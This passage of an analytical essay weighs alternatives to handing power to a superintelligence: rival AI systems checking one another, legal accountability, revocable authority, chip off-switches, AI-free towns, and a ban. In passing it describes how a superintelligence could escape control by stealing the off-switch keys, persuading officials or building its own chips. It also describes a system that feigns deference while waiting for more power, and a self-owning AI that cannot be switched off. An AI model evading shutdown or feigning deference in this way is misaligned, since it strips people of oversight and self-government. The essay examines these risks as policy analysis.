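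None of these executives defended a handover on the record. The claim that many people at Anthropic favour one depends on unnamed sources, some of whom may work for its competitors. Mowshowitz, who finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, suspects that "top AI executives" mostly means OpenAI. The evidence for OpenAI's position comes from remarks by individuals. Altman's is the closest to a company statement, since Ball gave only his own views in his lecture against the silent consensus. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed that consensus too.

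Obsolete also infers that Amodei's commitment to democracy is incompatible with his business, because no public would vote to build machines that replace its labour. Amodei hasn't accepted this. He told CBS News that he was open to "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, but that it would take years. The criticism is still serious, because he also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, before any such joint governance existed.

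### Many AI systems that answer to individuals

If every adult had an AI system that worked only for them, much as Altman and Parekh hope, the other systems would have both the means and a reason to stop any one that tried to seize power. This would protect people from a would-be dictator and from a single ruler with a hidden flaw. This arrangement also fits Zhou's view that no good can come of anyone taking absolute power. He wants a future that lets people perfect themselves, but he doesn't propose an institution to secure it.

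Under this proposal, the systems would restrain one another. Suppose ten of them guard a country, each has a 5% chance of being disloyal, and it takes six to seize power. If the chances are independent, the probability of a takeover is about three in a million. If all ten are copies of one model and would share any flaw, it is 5%. Even a 1% chance that all ten share such a flaw would make a takeover thousands of times more likely than independent failures would. Companies train their systems with similar methods and on much of the same human writing, so some shared flaws seem likely.

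The systems would also have to stay roughly equal in ability. If their abilities double every two years, a system six months ahead is only about 19% more capable than the rest. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and the others may be unable to stop it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak's version doesn't need equality. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and keep the aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became strong enough to endanger the world. This would restrain the misaligned systems, but people would have to rely on the leading systems' own alignment to make them obey. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His plan would need a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

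A balance between strong powers doesn't always protect weak ones. In the eighteenth century, the rivals Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, until none was left in 1795. AI systems loyal to their owners wouldn't do this deliberately, but they might still take decisions away from people by making deals. Two neighbours' systems could settle a quarrel over a fence within a second. Millions of such deals would need standing rules, which the systems could write faster than any parliament could read. People might end up living under laws that no human had voted for, even if every system had stayed loyal to its owner.

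### AI systems bound by human law

Companies are often far more powerful than the people who deal with them, yet courts can usually make them obey. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), explains that the law has always governed nonhuman persons through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. Over two thousand years, these nonhuman persons have included Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. In India, for example, a temple's idol can own land, and a human manager acts for it in court.

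AI agents can already publish and make transactions without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. Rajagopalan argues that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the real problem is enforcement. One remedy would be to require every AI system to have a named human who has the power to stop it and is penalized for failing to. That should work for an AI that books flights, but if a superintelligence broke the law, jailing the responsible human might not stop it.

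AI systems might instead have their own reasons to support the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others, which would give them an interest in courts that work. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would strengthen that interest. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, suggests giving AI systems the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership. Such rights might protect people's property while people still had something to trade. They would do less for self-government, since people would have no right to switch off an AI that owned itself.

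Engineers could also try to build a superintelligence that wants to obey the law. If they succeeded, people would keep the final say, because it would obey even a new law that restricted it or shut it down. But it could still influence legislators legally. Even if bribery were banned, it could give every legislator excellent free advice for twenty years, after which few of them might be willing to make decisions without it.

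The superintelligence would also need to know what to do if a parliament abolished elections. If it obeyed, it would help end self-government. If it refused, it would be judging which laws were legitimate, like the army in Alexander's Kemalist proposal, and nobody could overrule its judgement. Whether it obeyed would depend on its aims, since no police force could compel it.

### Authority that people can take back

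Amodei's distinction between tasks and government suggests a more cautious arrangement. People could lend AI systems authority over particular jobs, vote regularly on whether to continue, and take the authority back if they were unhappy. Even Obsolete, which rejects the utopia on the slide, sees some merit in handing over control where machines are better at getting people what they want. It objects to a few technologists permanently making that choice for everyone.

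The rules for the vote would affect who holds power when the public is divided. If an AI kept its authority until a majority voted to remove it, a divided public might leave it in charge by accident. If its authority lapsed every four years unless a majority renewed it, a divided public would get the power back at the end of the term.

Voters would also need to know how much they had delegated to AI. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get reports on how far AI companies have automated their own development. Hospitals, banks and ministries could publish similar reports, with estimates of how long they could keep running without AI.

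A vote to take back authority from AI is useless if people can no longer do the work themselves. Suppose doctors' careers last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and medical schools stop teaching diagnosis without AI. After 20 years, half of the doctors who could work without AI have retired. After 40 years they all have, and voters who dislike the AI system must either keep it or go without hospitals.

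To avoid this, a country could keep some hospitals and power stations under human operation and make the others practise without AI for a week every year. But human-run hospitals would make more mistakes, so more patients would die. A government could defend the policy as insurance, but it would face complaints after every avoidable death, and the public would see no benefit unless people needed to take back control.

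People would also need a way to enforce the vote, and the chip rules in AI 2040's Plan A include a possible one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chips in data centres would eventually have cryptographic software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt their work at any time. This could work as an off switch for a system that had no other chips to run on and couldn't break the software. But a superintelligence might steal the keys, persuade the officials who held them, or have built its own chips.

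The switch is therefore most useful before a system becomes much stronger than people. But it would be hard to persuade voters to use it then, because they would be acting on early warning signs, perhaps while the system was curing their relatives and had never disobeyed anyone.

### A guaranteed place outside AI rule

Most people might want AI rule even if a minority found it intolerable. A constitution could guarantee everyone certain rights and set aside land where the AI had no authority. Zhou and others who don't consent could govern themselves there without denying the new medicines to anyone else. Their towns would preserve human skills, and people elsewhere could compare their own lives with those of the towns' citizens.

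Some communities already live partly outside the societies around them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. India forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island, whose people have driven away or killed outsiders who landed there. The islanders govern themselves completely, but only because India, which they may never have heard of, leaves them alone when it could quickly end their independence.

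People in a town outside AI rule would depend on the superintelligence's restraint in the same way. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball gives a familiar reason for doubting written guarantees, which is that rulers with powerful enough AI would no longer need their people's cooperation. The title comes from James Madison's phrase for limits on power that exist only on paper. Ball's team at OpenAI is asking how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency, but it does not yet have a plan.

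A superintelligence might respect the towns because it would give up very little by doing so. That is weak protection, but it requires less of the superintelligence than the other arrangements do. The superintelligence wouldn't have to obey anyone or share power over the rest of the world, and even a slight regard for people's wishes might be enough.

A kinder superintelligence might find it harder to stay out of a self-governing town's affairs. In rich countries today, about five in every thousand children die before the age of five. A town that kept today's medicine might lose children at the same rate, while a superintelligence could save nearly all of them. It would have to let those children die or overrule their parents. The adults could accept the risk for themselves, but their children would have no choice.

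A fair compromise might be to let outside doctors treat any child in danger and let everyone choose at eighteen where to live. The parents would then have less self-government than the constitution promised them, and the town might not last. If couples had two children each and 30% of every generation left, the town's population would fall to about a sixth in five generations.

The superintelligence would also have a reason to inspect the town's computers, because somebody there might be building a rival. If it could enter any building to look for one, the townspeople would still be largely under its rule, even if they didn't use its services.

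### Not building superintelligence

If nobody builds a superintelligence, people don't have to find a way to hold it to an agreement. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing one. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in".

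The introduction to the statement mentions extinction as well as "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". In July 2026, the page listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

Taken literally, the first condition rules out a handover to an AI that nobody could control, however kind it was. But the statement doesn't specify who should have control, so a superintelligence that obeyed one company might satisfy it. It also doesn't define how much agreement counts as a consensus or who decides whether the public has bought in. Leaving these points open made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but a law would have to settle them.

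A ban would delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths but might also kill all 8 billion people alive. Counting only those lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the risk of extinction > 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

If five years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, each year of waiting would prevent more deaths than it caused. If the research then stalled, further waiting would do the opposite. Someone who also valued self-government would be willing to wait longer. Fewer people would die during the delay if weaker AI systems could find many of the cures, as the Future of Life Institute hopes. Its *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help to solve humanity's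 most pressing problems.

A ban would depend on people keeping an agreement with one another. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligence in the United States, pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules existed, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. But an American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory, so *Introducing Plan A* centres its proposal on a joint regime with China.

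Governments might enforce a limit through rules like Plan A's, which would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and submit to inspections. Any data centre that trained AI would have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove which code it was running. Critics have called this a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way, without becoming a dictatorship or making the pills very expensive.

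That is a good answer to the charge of tyranny, but it doesn't show that the rules would work. Society survives some people getting Adderall without a prescription, but a single illegal superintelligence could be a catastrophe. It helps that advanced chips are much harder to make in secret than pills, but better software may reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If that number fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 4,100 in five years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres, and the rules would become more intrusive the longer the ban lasted.

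Alexander and Mowshowitz both support a global pause but disagree about what to do if there isn't one. Alexander opposes telling safety-minded companies, employees and countries to stop on their own. He argues that if the race went on without them, the remaining competitors would be the ones who cared least about safety. Mowshowitz answers in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too.

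The answer depends partly on whether others would follow. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. If many people feel this way, a company that stopped might help bring about a law that many of its competitors would secretly welcome.

Ball has also called for an end to the AI race. In September 2026 he asked why he should envy another country for building machines faster if it can't control them either, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). He wanted international coordination, with governments as partners in work on alignment, security and monitoring.

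His Harvard lecture went further, according to The Harvard Salient. Ball suggested tighter constraints on AI systems, limiting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalizing the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared a ban would drive dangerous work underground. The Harvard Salient infers that taxpayers would end up funding a monopoly for a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, though Ball didn't propose this. A small group with exclusive knowledge of AI would be well placed to stage the sort of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

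Ball accepts that his approach could take away some of people's freedom. In the published lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company that does better without human managers. If such companies began to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he doesn't think this is happening yet. Unemployment is much lower than believers in the silent consensus would have predicted five or ten years ago if they had known what AI could do today.

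### Whether any alternative to handover could last

Mowshowitz doubts that people can have a superintelligence and keep control of it. He thinks every alternative to handing over control, except not building a superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He also thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. In *The Curve Bends You*, he writes that they seem to be fixing the practical problems of today's AI, with the intention of then having it work out how to align its successors. He considers this close to the worst possible plan, because each system could amplify the mistakes of the one before.

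One answer is that an arrangement needn't last forever. If Barak's monitoring held for ten years, people could use the time to find something better. People also replace constitutions that fail. France is on its fifth republic, and the French were still able to found a new one after each earlier one fell. But if people lost control to a superintelligence, they might never regain it. A temporary arrangement therefore helps only if people can replace it, or stop making AI more capable, before it fails.

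A ban may also be unstable. Governments would have to enforce it every year against companies and countries with much to gain from breaking it. Mowshowitz quotes a message from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, which says that betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organization's success in recent decades. Whatever their original goals, organizations end up speeding up the technology's development. Still, inspectors who found an illegal data centre could close it before anyone finished a superintelligence there, so people would have more chances to repair a broken ban than to take back power from a superintelligence.

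The most promising answer is to build a superintelligence that wants people to keep control. It would use its strength to make self-government safer, helping people defeat coups and rival AI systems, and it would let them correct or replace it. Anthropic claims it already trains Claude in roughly this direction. Zhou half-hopes that, by luck, a machine that receives power will remember what people wrote and choose to "hand the pen right back".

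Mowshowitz could object that this is still a handover, since people would govern only as long as the superintelligence wanted them to. On Pettit's account, they might remain unfree. But they would live very differently than under an AI ruler. Suppose a country voted to close its nuclear power stations and the superintelligence thought this was a serious mistake. An AI ruler would keep them open, whereas a superintelligence that wanted people to govern themselves would explain its objections and then help to close them.

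The superintelligence would have to remain just as willing to lose an argument over decisions much more important than closing power stations, including a vote to replace it with something it considered worse. Nobody knows how to check for that willingness in advance. A system that was only waiting for more power would also help to close the power stations. Until somebody can distinguish the two kinds of system, people who favour this answer have the same reason as Mowshowitz to put off building a superintelligence.
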